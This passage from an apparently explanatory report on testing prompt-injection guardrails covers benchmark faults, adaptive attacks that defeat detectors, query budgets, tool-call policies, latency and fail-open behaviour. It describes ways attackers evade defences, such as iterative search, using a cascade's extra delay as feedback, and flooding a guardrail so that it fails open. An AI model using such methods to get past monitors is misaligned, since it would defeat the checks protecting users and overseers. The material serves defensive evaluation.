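| Whether the agent sent an email to the attacker's address | No | Attack failed |

The second verdict is correct, because looking up vendors' names was part of the user's task and no data left the company. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs both ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% (56 runs) when scored by tool name alone and 1.2% (three runs) when the arguments were checked too.

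Strictly checking the arguments of an agent's function calls can miss cases where an attacker took control of the agent. For example, AgentDojo does not count an attack as successful if the agent tries to obey the attacker but sends money to the wrong account. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore also reports a looser rate that includes failed attempts. The strict rate is better for measuring harm, and the looser one for measuring how often attackers take control of the agent. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), four of the five benchmarks it reviewed rely mainly on yes-or-no matching of text, function calls or the state of the environment, so a poorly chosen rule could distort many published results.

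A third fault made defences look more restrictive than they were. The harness used one small set of files and emails for every task, so some harmless tasks failed because the file they needed did not exist. It recorded these failures as legitimate requests that the defence had wrongly blocked. Shaw noticed a high rate of these "false rejections" even for an agent with no defence, which by definition cannot have any. Separating out the failures unrelated to a defence cut the rate from 10.3% to 6.7% in Shaw's own runs.

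Finally, the harness saved only percentages, not the agent's tool calls or final answers, so nobody could have found the other three faults from its reports.

Together, these faults could change the conclusion about a whole model. The original benchmark gave Llama-3.1-8B an attack success rate of 62.8%. In Shaw's corrected harness, the agent read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks but never followed it. This shows that the original figure was unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. By the rule of three, zero successes in 43 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%, and Shaw warns that cruder or better-adapted attacks might work.

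### Similar faults in well-known benchmarks

Shaw audited only one benchmark, but *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports comparable faults in two widely used ones. In Agent Security Bench, the harness added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent could also get a perfect usefulness score by calling every available tool, whether or not it completed the task.

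AgentDojo's faults mostly affected task completion under attack. Some injections overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so no defence could have saved the task. Some checks were also too rigid. One failed the agent for sending an extra message, even if it had also sent the right message to the right person. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected these problems, GPT-4o's task completion under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2% with no defence added. AgentDojo's original figures therefore overstate how much attacks disrupt an agent's work, though they can still show large differences between defences tested on the same tasks.

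An attack success rate of zero can also result from the test setup. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero under its default instructions, but the researchers found in the records that it often put off financial actions to ask for more details. They added an instruction to act without asking for clarification, so that the test would measure resistance to attacks instead of general hesitation.

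### What a sound fixed test can still show

Most of these faults are preventable. Shaw's harness does not start unless it can place the attack where the scenario specifies, the user's task involves reading the item that contains the attack, and the task is possible in the test environment. It also saves every tool call with its arguments. Shire and Kim put each original prompt and all its paraphrases on the same side of the split to keep near-copies of training examples out of the test. They also published checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, so that others can confirm they are using the same test.

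A sound fixed test is good at revealing large gaps. If an attack works on the unprotected agent and a guardrail misses most plain versions of it, an attacker doesn't need a cleverer one. ProtectAI v2 detected only 8% of indirect injections, which is enough reason not to rely on it alone for an assistant that reads outside email. Deepset v2's 82.4% false-positive rate rules it out for almost any application that blocks flagged messages. High scores are weaker evidence, because the tool may have seen similar data before.

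Fixed tests are also the best way to find regressions, where an update makes a product worse. Suppose a guardrail catches 180 of 200 attacks before an update and 170 afterwards. If the two versions had faced different random samples of attacks, the drop from 90% to 85% could easily be chance. With the same 200 attacks, the tester can compare the two versions' results on each attack. Perhaps the new version misses 12 attacks that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed. If the update had made no real difference, each of those 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. This calculation assumes that verdicts don't vary from run to run, so a tester should first run the old version twice to see how many change on their own.

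A company that builds such a test should keep the cases private. Otherwise the vendor may train on them, which would raise the tool's score even if it is no better at catching other attacks. The company should add new attacks as a separate set and keep the old one, so that it can cover recent threats and still compare the tool with earlier versions.

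## How well do the tools hold up against attackers who adapt?

Most guardrails do much worse against attackers who can revise a failed attempt than against a fixed list of attacks. In a large study from 2025, such attackers succeeded in 71 to 94% of cases against four well-known detectors on one model. Policies that restrict an agent's tool calls have held up better so far, but researchers have not tested them as hard.

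### Why the strongest attacker counts

Security engineers usually judge a defence by the strongest attacker it might face. They assume that this attacker knows how the defence works, a principle the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. This assumption is realistic for many guardrails, since anyone can download and study Prompt Guard or PIGuard. Averaging results over attackers would be misleading, because once one person finds an attack that works, others can copy it.

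*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker, a person or a program, proposes some attacks, tries them on the defended application, scores the results and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker designs attacks for a particular defence, while an iterative-adaptive attacker revises attacks after seeing the results, perhaps without knowing what the defence is. Many tests include neither kind. In PIDS-Bench, for instance, Shire and Kim gave the attacker no feedback from the detector.

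### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Three change the prompt, three retrain the model, four are separate detectors, and two rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. The preprint came out in October 2025, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference.

They used four kinds of attack:

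- gradient methods, which calculate from a model's internals which changes to the text would help
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes
- automated search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts
- a human competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes

For each of the 12 defences, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

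The table shows results for automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
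| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so every defence would have scored perfectly on a fixed test. Under adaptive search, Prompt Guard made no difference. Protect AI's detector appears to have made things worse, but the comparison is inexact because the researchers left out some impossible attacks when they calculated the detector's rate.

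According to the paper, attack success against the two prompt-based defences rose from "as low as 1%" to over 95%. The 1% figure is for spotlighting combined with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise was smaller because the fixed attack already succeeded in more than a fifth of cases against both defences.

PIGuard did best of the four detectors, but it also stopped the agent from doing much of its work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, task completion fell from 74% without a defence to 39% with PIGuard.

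The detectors did slow the attackers down. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search needed a median of 13 queries with no defence and between 21 and 46 with a detector. The extra queries are a real obstacle if someone is watching for failed attempts, but otherwise a small one.

People as a group did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each case and the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a defence is secure, because people broke all nine combinations that the search had failed to break.

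### Did the attackers have an unfair advantage?

The tests gave attackers some information that real attackers may not have. The search saw the detector's confidence scores and verdicts, and the human competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an outsider usually can't. But the search was limited to 800 queries per case, and successful searches needed far fewer, with medians between 13 and 110 depending on the model and defence. The human competitors didn't know which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

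AutoDojo is a better test of the objection because its attacker has much less information. Ma and colleagues gave the attacker six rounds of revision, did not reveal the defence, and told it only how many times each injection had succeeded. Each round covers several user tasks, so the attacker gets more than six runs of the agent. These are the results for three filters protecting GPT-4o-mini.

| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
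| --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, so all three filters helped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, PIGuard let through only 4.6% of attacks. The objection is therefore partly right, since rates of 70 to 90% probably overstate how often a less informed attacker would succeed. But the fixed tests understated that success rate, especially for PIGuard, which had looked perfect in them.

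The filters also worked less well when the user left more decisions to the agent. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to follow all the instructions in a document, such as a to-do list.

**Query limits** help most when the attacker has to practise on the live application, because they can't stop anyone from practising on a downloaded copy of the guardrail. That practice is more useful the more closely the copy matches the target. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed successful sequences of attacks against three models. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they were developed against, but in only 12% on the other two. Query limits are therefore less effective against an attacker who can reproduce a company's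 whole set-up than against one who can only guess at it.

Hiding a tool's scores gives attackers less information per attempt, but it doesn't stop them from searching for a way past the tool. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack could defeat leading jailbreak classifiers with no feedback except whether each query was flagged. The attack triggered many flags, so a provider that looks for patterns across queries may be able to detect it.

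**Account bans** limit how many flagged attempts an attacker can make from one account. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attempts are independent, and the provider bans an account after ten failures. An attacker with one account succeeds about 18% of the time, but one with 20 accounts succeeds about 98% of the time. Linking related queries across accounts would help. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that judging similar queries together cut the success of two standard attacks from 77–80% to 0–9%, though attackers who adapted to this defence still got through. Bans are also less useful against indirect injections, because the sender of a malicious email may have no account with the application.

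In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built a deliberately well-informed attacker that gets many tries. They point out that each failed attempt in real life is a chance to get caught, and they say their attacker's success rates do not estimate real-world risk. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but a 90% success rate doesn't mean that 90% of real attacks will succeed.

Nasr and colleagues say detectors are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and call them a useful but limited part of a wider defence. Detectors seem useful against attackers who copy a known prompt from the internet.

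### How success grows with the attacker's budget

Testing a system with a single attack attempt reveals little about how it will cope with a persistent attacker. In a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from every earlier reply, while the defending model started afresh each round.

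In 945 contests, attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time in the first round and 8 to 17% within 15 rounds. The success rate was still rising at round 15. These tests used models without guardrail products or working tools, so they show the effect of persistence but don't measure how well any product works.

Learning from earlier replies mattered more than the number of attempts. In a smaller experiment with 15 tries per contest, an attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its previous attempts and none of 36 when it couldn't. When the defending model could also see the earlier exchanges, attack success fell from 57% to 31%, although each figure comes from only 54 contests.

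In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report how allowing attackers more queries affects results on newer models. They had 16 attacking agents share notes and make up to 320 queries per scenario. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote similar figures from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5 as a programming agent. The rows below come from different tests, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

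| Model under attack | Success with a smaller budget | Success with a larger budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Jain and colleagues) | 0% in 1 round | 7.9% in 15 rounds |
| GPT-5.4 (Jain and colleagues) | 0% in 1 round | 9.5% in 15 rounds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jain and colleagues) | 1.0% in 1 round | 16.8% in 15 rounds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 4.7% in 1 attempt | 63.0% in 100 attempts |
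| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Kurakin and colleagues) | 66% in 150 queries | 90% in 320 queries |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Kurakin and colleagues) | 13% in 150 queries | 34% in 320 queries |

A tester can't calculate the success rate over 100 attempts from the success rate of a single attempt. If every attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but Anthropic measured 63%. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to break than others. A tester therefore has to measure success at several numbers of attempts and report the rate for each.

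Results also depend on how strong the attacking model is. With 150 queries, three weaker Gemini models had almost no success against Gemini 4 Argon, while Argon itself broke 13% of the scenarios. A good result can therefore go out of date when a stronger attacking model appears, even if the defence hasn't changed.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external protections for these tests, and the attacker's goals were harmless but unrelated tool calls. The success rates therefore measure how well the models ignore planted instructions, not how often a protected product would cause harm. In a small separate test with Google's protections on, the attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries.

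### Policies enforced outside the model

An attacker can't get past a policy on tool calls just by rewording the attack. They have to do the damage through permitted calls or get the policy changed.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, an open-source tool that checks each call an agent makes against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can update them while the agent works, so the adaptive attack tried to get this model to permit the harmful call.

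| AgentDojo tasks | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up against the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. On average it did worse than the fixed attack, perhaps because wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The test used one hand-written attack and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which ignored the injections in the office tasks even without a defence. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds tools of this kind. Progent's protection also reduced task completion under attack from 45% to about 26%.

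Ma and colleagues' results are stronger evidence, because their attacker revised its injections after seeing how well they worked. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time against no defence. Progent reduced ordinary task completion by at most seven points on any model. Attack success against DRIFT, which also uses a language model to judge instructions, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL and ROPE, which some of the same researchers developed, track where data came from, and both resisted rewording as long as their policies were correct. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of task completion on four of the five models.

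These results favour policies outside the model, though Narisetty and colleagues note that no one has yet tested such policies with a systematic attack like the one that broke the 12 earlier defences. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out because it plans its actions before reading untrusted data, so their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases. A harder test would use tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads, and would let the attacker try to do damage through permitted calls.

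### What a report on an adaptive test should disclose

A success rate from an adaptive test is hard to interpret without the conditions behind it. The report should state:

- **Attacker knowledge:** whether the attacker knew the defence, the user's task and the system prompt, and whether feedback included scores, the agent's reasoning, or only success and failure
- **Query budget:** the maximum number of runs per scenario, the number that successful attacks typically needed, and any practice on other copies
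- **Rounds:** how many times the attacker could revise an attack, and whether the attacker and the defence remembered earlier rounds
- **Attacker:** which model or people carried out the attacks, and how many independent attempts they made
- **Results:** the best attacker's success rate as well as the average, with the same figures for the unprotected application

A defence can have a low average attack success rate and still fail against the best attacks. In the human competition, a defence called MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%. That would discourage a casual attacker, but people still found attacks that worked. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with the Prompt Guard detector than without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often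 they resubmitted attacks that worked.

Averages across scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.9% of its contests in Jain and colleagues' main test. But in a follow-up test of a scenario where it had to protect a previous user's password, it lost 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company whose assistant handles passwords needs the figure for that scenario.

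Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting how many different attack techniques worked as well as the success rate, because an attacker can get a high rate by repeating one trick. In a test they cite, a search that concentrated on known weaknesses had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a broader search had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. The concentrated search gives a better idea of how easily an attacker can get in, but developers get a longer list of faults to fix from the broader one.

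## How much delay and cost does a live check add?

A specialised guardrail usually adds less than half a second to a request, and a general model used as a judge usually adds between half a second and two and a half seconds. Prices range from a fraction of a cent to about $1.36 per thousand checks. These are averages, measured mostly on short texts. A long document can take far longer, and when an agent waits for dozens of checks in one task, some will probably be slow.

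### Where the time goes

The delay is the time between the application sending a text to the guardrail and receiving the verdict. Some of this is network time, which is negligible if the two run on the same machine. The text may then wait behind other requests. After that, the guardrail's model reads the text and produces a verdict, and both steps take longer with more tokens.

Text length can greatly affect the delay. Waibl and colleagues report that PIGuard's mean delay across six datasets was 0.21 seconds, but this average isn't typical of any of them. The delay was about 0.03 seconds on five datasets and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, a collection of long jailbreak prompts.

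How much the judging model writes can affect delay even more. When Delaunay had Qwen3.5-4B judge possible injections, a one-letter answer took a median of 0.11 seconds, a short structured answer took 0.98 seconds, and an answer preceded by written reasoning took 28.6 seconds.

Queueing is easy to overlook because most tests send one text at a time. The largest decision model in Delaunay's audit, Clef-27B, completed at most 0.6 requests a second on a graphics card without enough memory to hold it. If one request arrived every second, the queue would grow by 24 requests a minute. A request arriving at the end of the first minute would wait about 40 seconds for a check that takes 0.8 seconds on its own.

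The delay also depends on the server's settings. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) measured a median of 14.3 milliseconds for their own guardrail in one configuration and 32.75 milliseconds in another. They also measured a median of 37 milliseconds for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, while BELLS-O reported a mean of 190 milliseconds for the same version on input prompts. Figures from different tests are therefore a poor basis for choosing between two products.

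Some published delay figures leave out part of the work. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) first timed a guardrail on precomputed text features and reported a mean of 11.5 milliseconds. With live requests and the same settings, the mean was 41.6 milliseconds. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a developer's evaluation of its own commercial guardrail, also reports a low total delay, calculated from separate timing samples for each stage.

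| Source | Conditions | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waibl and colleagues | One text at a time | Queueing; network time for guardrails run locally |
| Delaunay | One text at a time, on one local machine, after warm-up | Queueing; network time |
| Oblakov and colleagues | One request in progress at a time | Queueing |
| Chen | 130 live requests to a warmed-up server | Queueing; the customer's network |
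| Goehausen and Sousa | Stages timed on warmed-up production machines | Cold starts, queues during bursts of traffic, irregular delays between data centres |

### Times and prices in BELLS-O

The table gives the mean delay and cost of checking one input prompt in BELLS-O's content-moderation test. Waibl and colleagues called the hosted services from a single server in the United States and set the general models to reason as little as possible.

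| Guardrail | Type | Where it ran | Mean delay | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | Locally | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | Hosted | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | Hosted | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| Ministral 3B | General | Hosted | 0.43 s | $0.029 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | Hosted | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | Hosted | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
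| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | Hosted | 1.42 s | $0.39 |
| X-Guard | Specialised | Locally | 1.44 s | $0.96 |

A response time of half a second roughly separates specialised guardrails from general models. Ministral 3B was the only general model below it, and X-Guard was the only specialised guardrail far above it. But part of the gap comes from the test setup, because the local guardrails had no network delay. Among hosted products alone, the specialised ones were about three times as fast as the general models on content moderation, compared with five times across all the systems tested.

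The cost of a local guardrail depends heavily on batching, or processing many texts together on one graphics processor (GPU). Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B cost $0.129 per 1,000 input prompts when it handled them one at a time and $0.004 in batches of 512. Some of that thirtyfold saving came from the hardware, because Waibl and colleagues ran the batches on a slower GPU that cost $1.50 an hour instead of $2.39.

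Batching makes each prompt cheaper to check but doesn't speed up its verdict. The batched run averaged about 10 milliseconds per prompt, but each prompt had to wait for its full batch of 512, which took around five seconds. That delay is fine for reviewing old logs. A live chat would need much smaller batches, and its cost would probably fall between the two figures.

The local prices also assume that the GPU is never idle. For the 100,000 prompts in the live day described earlier, Qwen3Guard would need about 5.3 hours of computing if it processed one prompt at a time, which would cost $13. But a company that rented the GPU around the clock would pay $57 for the day. GPT-5.2 would cost about $49 for the same prompts, so a small specialised model is not necessarily cheaper to run than a large general one. With ten times the traffic, the company could batch prompts on the same GPU and still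 pay $57, while GPT-5.2 would cost about $490.

Longer texts also cost more to check. GPT-5.2 cost $0.95 per 1,000 items when it checked the model's answer along with the prompt, nearly twice its price for prompts alone.

### Before the model, beside it or on the stream

A check can run before the model starts, alongside it, or on the answer as it appears. Suppose a check takes 0.2 seconds, the model needs 0.6 seconds to produce its first word, and it then writes a 300-token answer at 60 tokens a second. The table shows the effect of running one check at each point.

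| Position of the check | User sees first words after | What has happened before the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the model | 0.8 s | Nothing has reached the model |
| Beside the model, with the answer held back | 0.6 s | The model has read the text and started work |
| On the complete answer, before delivery | 5.8 s | The model has written the whole answer |
| On the stream, in blocks of 60 tokens held until they pass | 1.8 s | The user has read any earlier blocks |
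| On the stream, with nothing held back | 0.6 s | The user has seen up to 72 tokens of the first block and what follows it |

Running the check in parallel with the model hides the delay as long as the check finishes before the model does. The company still pays for some of the model's work on requests that it then blocks. The application can withhold an answer after the model has written it, but with an agent it also has to hold back every tool call until the verdict arrives. Otherwise, the agent could send an email in the first 0.2 seconds that the guardrail would have stopped, and the email can't be recalled.

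A guardrail checking a streamed answer can read only the latest block, but it may then miss harm that is spread over several. Rereading the whole answer so far after each block would process 900 tokens in this example instead of 300, which roughly triples the reading cost. BELLS-O timed complete answers, so its output figures don't show how well or how quickly its guardrails would handle partial ones.

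Chen describes another way to monitor an answer in progress, using a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. This avoids running a second large model. But the classifier works only with the model it was built for, and it can't screen a text before that model reads it. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a company doesn't have if it uses a closed model through a provider's service.

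### What forty checks add to an agent's task

Goehausen and Sousa report that Gate AI delays half of requests by at most 53 milliseconds (the median, or p50) and 95% by at most 571 milliseconds (the 95th percentile, or p95), with a mean of 104 milliseconds. About 90% of requests stop after a fast first stage, and the other 10% go on to a second stage that takes roughly half a second longer. The delays therefore form two clusters, with the mean between them.

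Suppose an agent reads messages, searches files and calls tools, and has to wait for 40 checks in a row. The expected total delay is 40 times the mean, or about 4.2 seconds. Multiplying the median by 40 gives 2.1 seconds, but the agent would finish that quickly only if all 40 checks stopped at the first stage. If the delays are independent, that happens in about 1.5% of tasks (0.9^40).

Although only 5% of checks exceed the 95th percentile, a task with 40 checks has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of including at least one that does. If every check takes either 53 or about 563 milliseconds, an assumption that matches the reported mean, 95% of tasks would spend no more than about 5.7 seconds on checks. Multiplying the 95th percentile by 40 gives 23 seconds, which is too pessimistic.

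These percentages assume that whether one text goes to the second stage is independent of whether the others do, which is doubtful here. An agent working through a folder of security reports might send nearly every text to the second stage, while one reading lunch invitations might send none. The expected total of 4.2 seconds would still hold on average across all tasks, but a few tasks would account for more of the waiting.

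Running checks at the same time has limited benefit, because an agent that needs every verdict before continuing must wait for the slowest check. If the agent opens ten documents at once, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes to the second stage.

### Cascades

Gate AI's two stages form a cascade, in which a fast check settles the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a slower check. Chen describes another cascade, COGNIT-Guard, in more detail. Its first stage uses word frequencies and decision trees to estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful. If the probability of either verdict, safe or harmful, is at least 70%, that verdict stands. Otherwise, a small language model on a separate chip decides.

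| Step | Mean time |
| --- | --- |
| First check | 38.9 ms |
| Passing a doubtful prompt to the other chip | 28.8 ms |
| Second check | 21.8 ms |
| Total for a doubtful prompt | 89.5 ms |

In a live test of a two-stage cascade, 123 of 130 prompts needed only the first check. The mean delay was 41.6 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 76.3. Sending every prompt straight to the model on the second chip would have taken about 50.6 milliseconds, so the cascade saved only about 9 milliseconds per prompt. The saving was small because the second model, which was expected to be slower, ran faster than the first check once a prompt reached it. Cascades save much more when the second stage is a large general model that takes a second or costs far more per call.

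The confidence threshold controls how many prompts go to the second stage. In Chen's offline test of 635 prompts, raising it from 70% to 80% increased the share passed on from 8% to 34% and cut the false-positive rate from 2.5% to zero. The live test used the 70% threshold and also had no false positives, but it included only 48 legitimate prompts. By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could still be around 6%.

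If the first stage of a cascade gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the text never reaches the second stage. An attacker therefore only has to get the simpler model to classify an attack as harmless with high confidence, and doesn't have to fool the better model. The cascade's average accuracy can hide this weakness, so tests with adaptive attacks would be more useful if they recorded which stage let each attack through.

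The delay may also help an attacker. With Gate AI, an extra half-second suggests that the first stage was uncertain, and an attacker can use that as feedback when rewording an attack. The application could hide this by returning every verdict after the same delay, but it would then lose most of the speed gained from the cascade.

### When no verdict arrives

A guardrail can time out, crash or return something the application can't read. The traffic then either passes unchecked, if the guardrail fails open, or stops, if it fails closed. Failing open keeps the application running, but attacks can cause more failures than ordinary messages do, so the share of attacks that pass unchecked can be higher than the overall failure rate.

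In Delaunay's audit, Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens while reasoning on 39% of attacks but only 3% of benign queries. The test counted these unfinished answers as "benign", so the guardrail failed open and caught only 55% of attacks. Its verdicts were 97% accurate on the queries it finished.

Failing closed, by counting the unfinished answers as attacks instead, would have raised detection to about 95% and the false-positive rate from zero to 2.7%. On the live day described earlier, that rate would have blocked about 2,700 legitimate requests. The problem depends on the model. Gemma4-8B never reached the limit when it reasoned, and it caught 83% of attacks.

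BELLS-O contains a similar pattern, but it doesn't appear in the headline detection rates because Waibl and colleagues left out replies with no usable verdict, such as a written refusal where the prompt asked for a 0 or 1. In the jailbreak test, the small general model gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 29% of the harmful prompts and 9% of the harmless ones. Its reported detection rate on the set built with 13 disguises was 70%. That rate would have been about 54% if prompts without a verdict were counted as let through, or about 77% if they were counted as blocked.

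A timeout can create the same bias in a cascade. If a company gives Gate AI 200 milliseconds to respond, roughly 10% of requests would miss the deadline, and they would be the ones the first stage flagged as doubtful. Failing open would let all of them through without the second check, while failing closed would block every legitimate message that needed it.

The better choice depends on what the application is about to do. A chatbot that recommends recipes can reasonably fail open and record the missed check. An agent about to transfer money should fail closed or ask a person. A middle option is to fall back on a simpler check. Qwen3.5-4B's one-letter answers took 0.11 seconds and, with a tuned threshold, caught 95% of the attacks in the same test. Falling back on them would have been much safer than assuming the text was benign.

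Attackers can also cause failures deliberately by flooding the guardrail with requests. An attack could then get through unchecked if the guardrail fails open, or the application could go offline if it fails closed. A load test should therefore continue after the guardrail starts to time out, to confirm that it fails open or closed as the application's owner chose.

### Writing a latency requirement that can be tested

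"The guardrail must respond in under 150 milliseconds" is too vague to test, because Gate AI would pass on its mean of 104 milliseconds and fail on its 95th percentile of 571. A usable requirement for a chat application might read:

> At 50 requests a second, with texts from our own traffic, 95% of checks must return a verdict within 150 milliseconds and 99% within 700 milliseconds. We measure from our application server. Timeouts and errors count as late.

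The company should also say how long its texts are, since a test on short messages is a poor guide to the delay on contracts. Reporting results for short and long texts separately would keep many quick checks from hiding the slow ones, as happened in PIGuard's average. If the guardrail sometimes restarts or adds new machines during busy periods, the test should include those periods.

Passing a small test is weak evidence about the 95th percentile of delay. If exactly 5% of checks are late in the long run, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 late ones, and often fewer by chance. A tester can be 95% confident that the true share is below 5% only if no more than 38 of the 1,000 are late. This assumes that late checks are independent, but they tend to cluster when a server is busy, so spreading the test over several days is safer.

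An agent also needs a limit for the whole task, such as "95% of tasks must spend no more than six seconds waiting for checks". The tester has to time complete tasks to verify this, because the median and 95th percentile delays for a single check don't determine the total wait.

Finally, the detection test should use the same timeout and rule for missing verdicts as the live application. Otherwise, a guardrail could meet its live time limit by letting difficult cases through, while its advertised detection rate came from a test with no time limit.

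## How does the way a tool is deployed change what it can stop?

A guardrail can only stop an attack that passes through it, so the same detector can block a malicious email in one deployment and never receive it in another. For example, a guardrail attached to a model call in Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, checks the user's prompt and the model's answer. It does not check the results that tools return, the tools' descriptions or the arguments of the model's tool calls, according to Amazon's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. An email agent normally receives its mail as a tool result, so this guardrail would miss an instruction hidden in an email, however good its detector was.

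AMTSO credits a product for preventing harm wherever it acts, but the form of deployment decides which attacks it has a chance to stop.

### Five forms of deployment

| Form | What it can check | Who sets it up | Where the text goes | How traffic can avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library in the application's code | Anything the developer connects it to, including retrieved content, tool arguments and memory | The application's developers | Nowhere else, if the detector runs locally | Through code that skips the check |
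| Separate checking service | Whatever the application sends it | The application's developers, who also write the code that blocks | The service's servers | Through code that doesn't call the service or ignores its verdict |
| Gateway | Requests to models and their answers; tool traffic only if that passes through too | The team that runs the network | The gateway, and often a hosted checking service behind it | Through a direct connection to a model or tool |
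| Feature of the cloud model platform | Prompts and answers; tool traffic on some platforms | A developer or administrator, mostly through settings | The cloud provider | Through an unsupported endpoint or model, or another provider |
| Browser or endpoint component | What an employee types, pastes or reads on their device | The IT department, with no change to the application | Depends on the product | From a device without the component, or through an agent on a server |

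A library gives developers the most control. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows how to add checks before the model reads a request, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns a result. If the check before a tool runs finds a problem, the library cancels the tool call.

Coverage still depends on details of the code. AWS's sample checks a tool's arguments only if they are plain text, so it would skip an email's recipients if the tool took them as a list. It also labels tool results as "output" when it sends them for checking, but the setup example in AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the prompt-attack filter a strength setting only for input. Anyone who copies the sample should therefore test whether it detects an injection in a tool result.

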